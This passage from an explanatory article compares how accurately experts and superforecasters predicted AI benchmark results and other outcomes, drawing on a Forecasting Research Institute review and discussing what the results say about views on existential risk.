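The tournament can also test which group understood AI better, because some of its questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups turn out to have underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The figures are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

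| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This gives some support to the claim that people who know a field see what is coming sooner than outsiders, but the support is limited because the four questions are closely related. A general belief that AI would advance quickly would have helped with all of them, so they are closer to one successful prediction than four. The experts' forecasts also weren't very accurate. Their 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad result gives a Brier score of 0.84, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have received for a forecast of 50%.

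Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views about existential risk. This evidence therefore gives sceptics no grounds to dismiss the worried experts as bad forecasters, but the experts' better results on AI benchmarks don't show that they are right about extinction.

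More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration will have to reconsider their belief that the world changes slowly, but they could still doubt that AGI would kill everyone.
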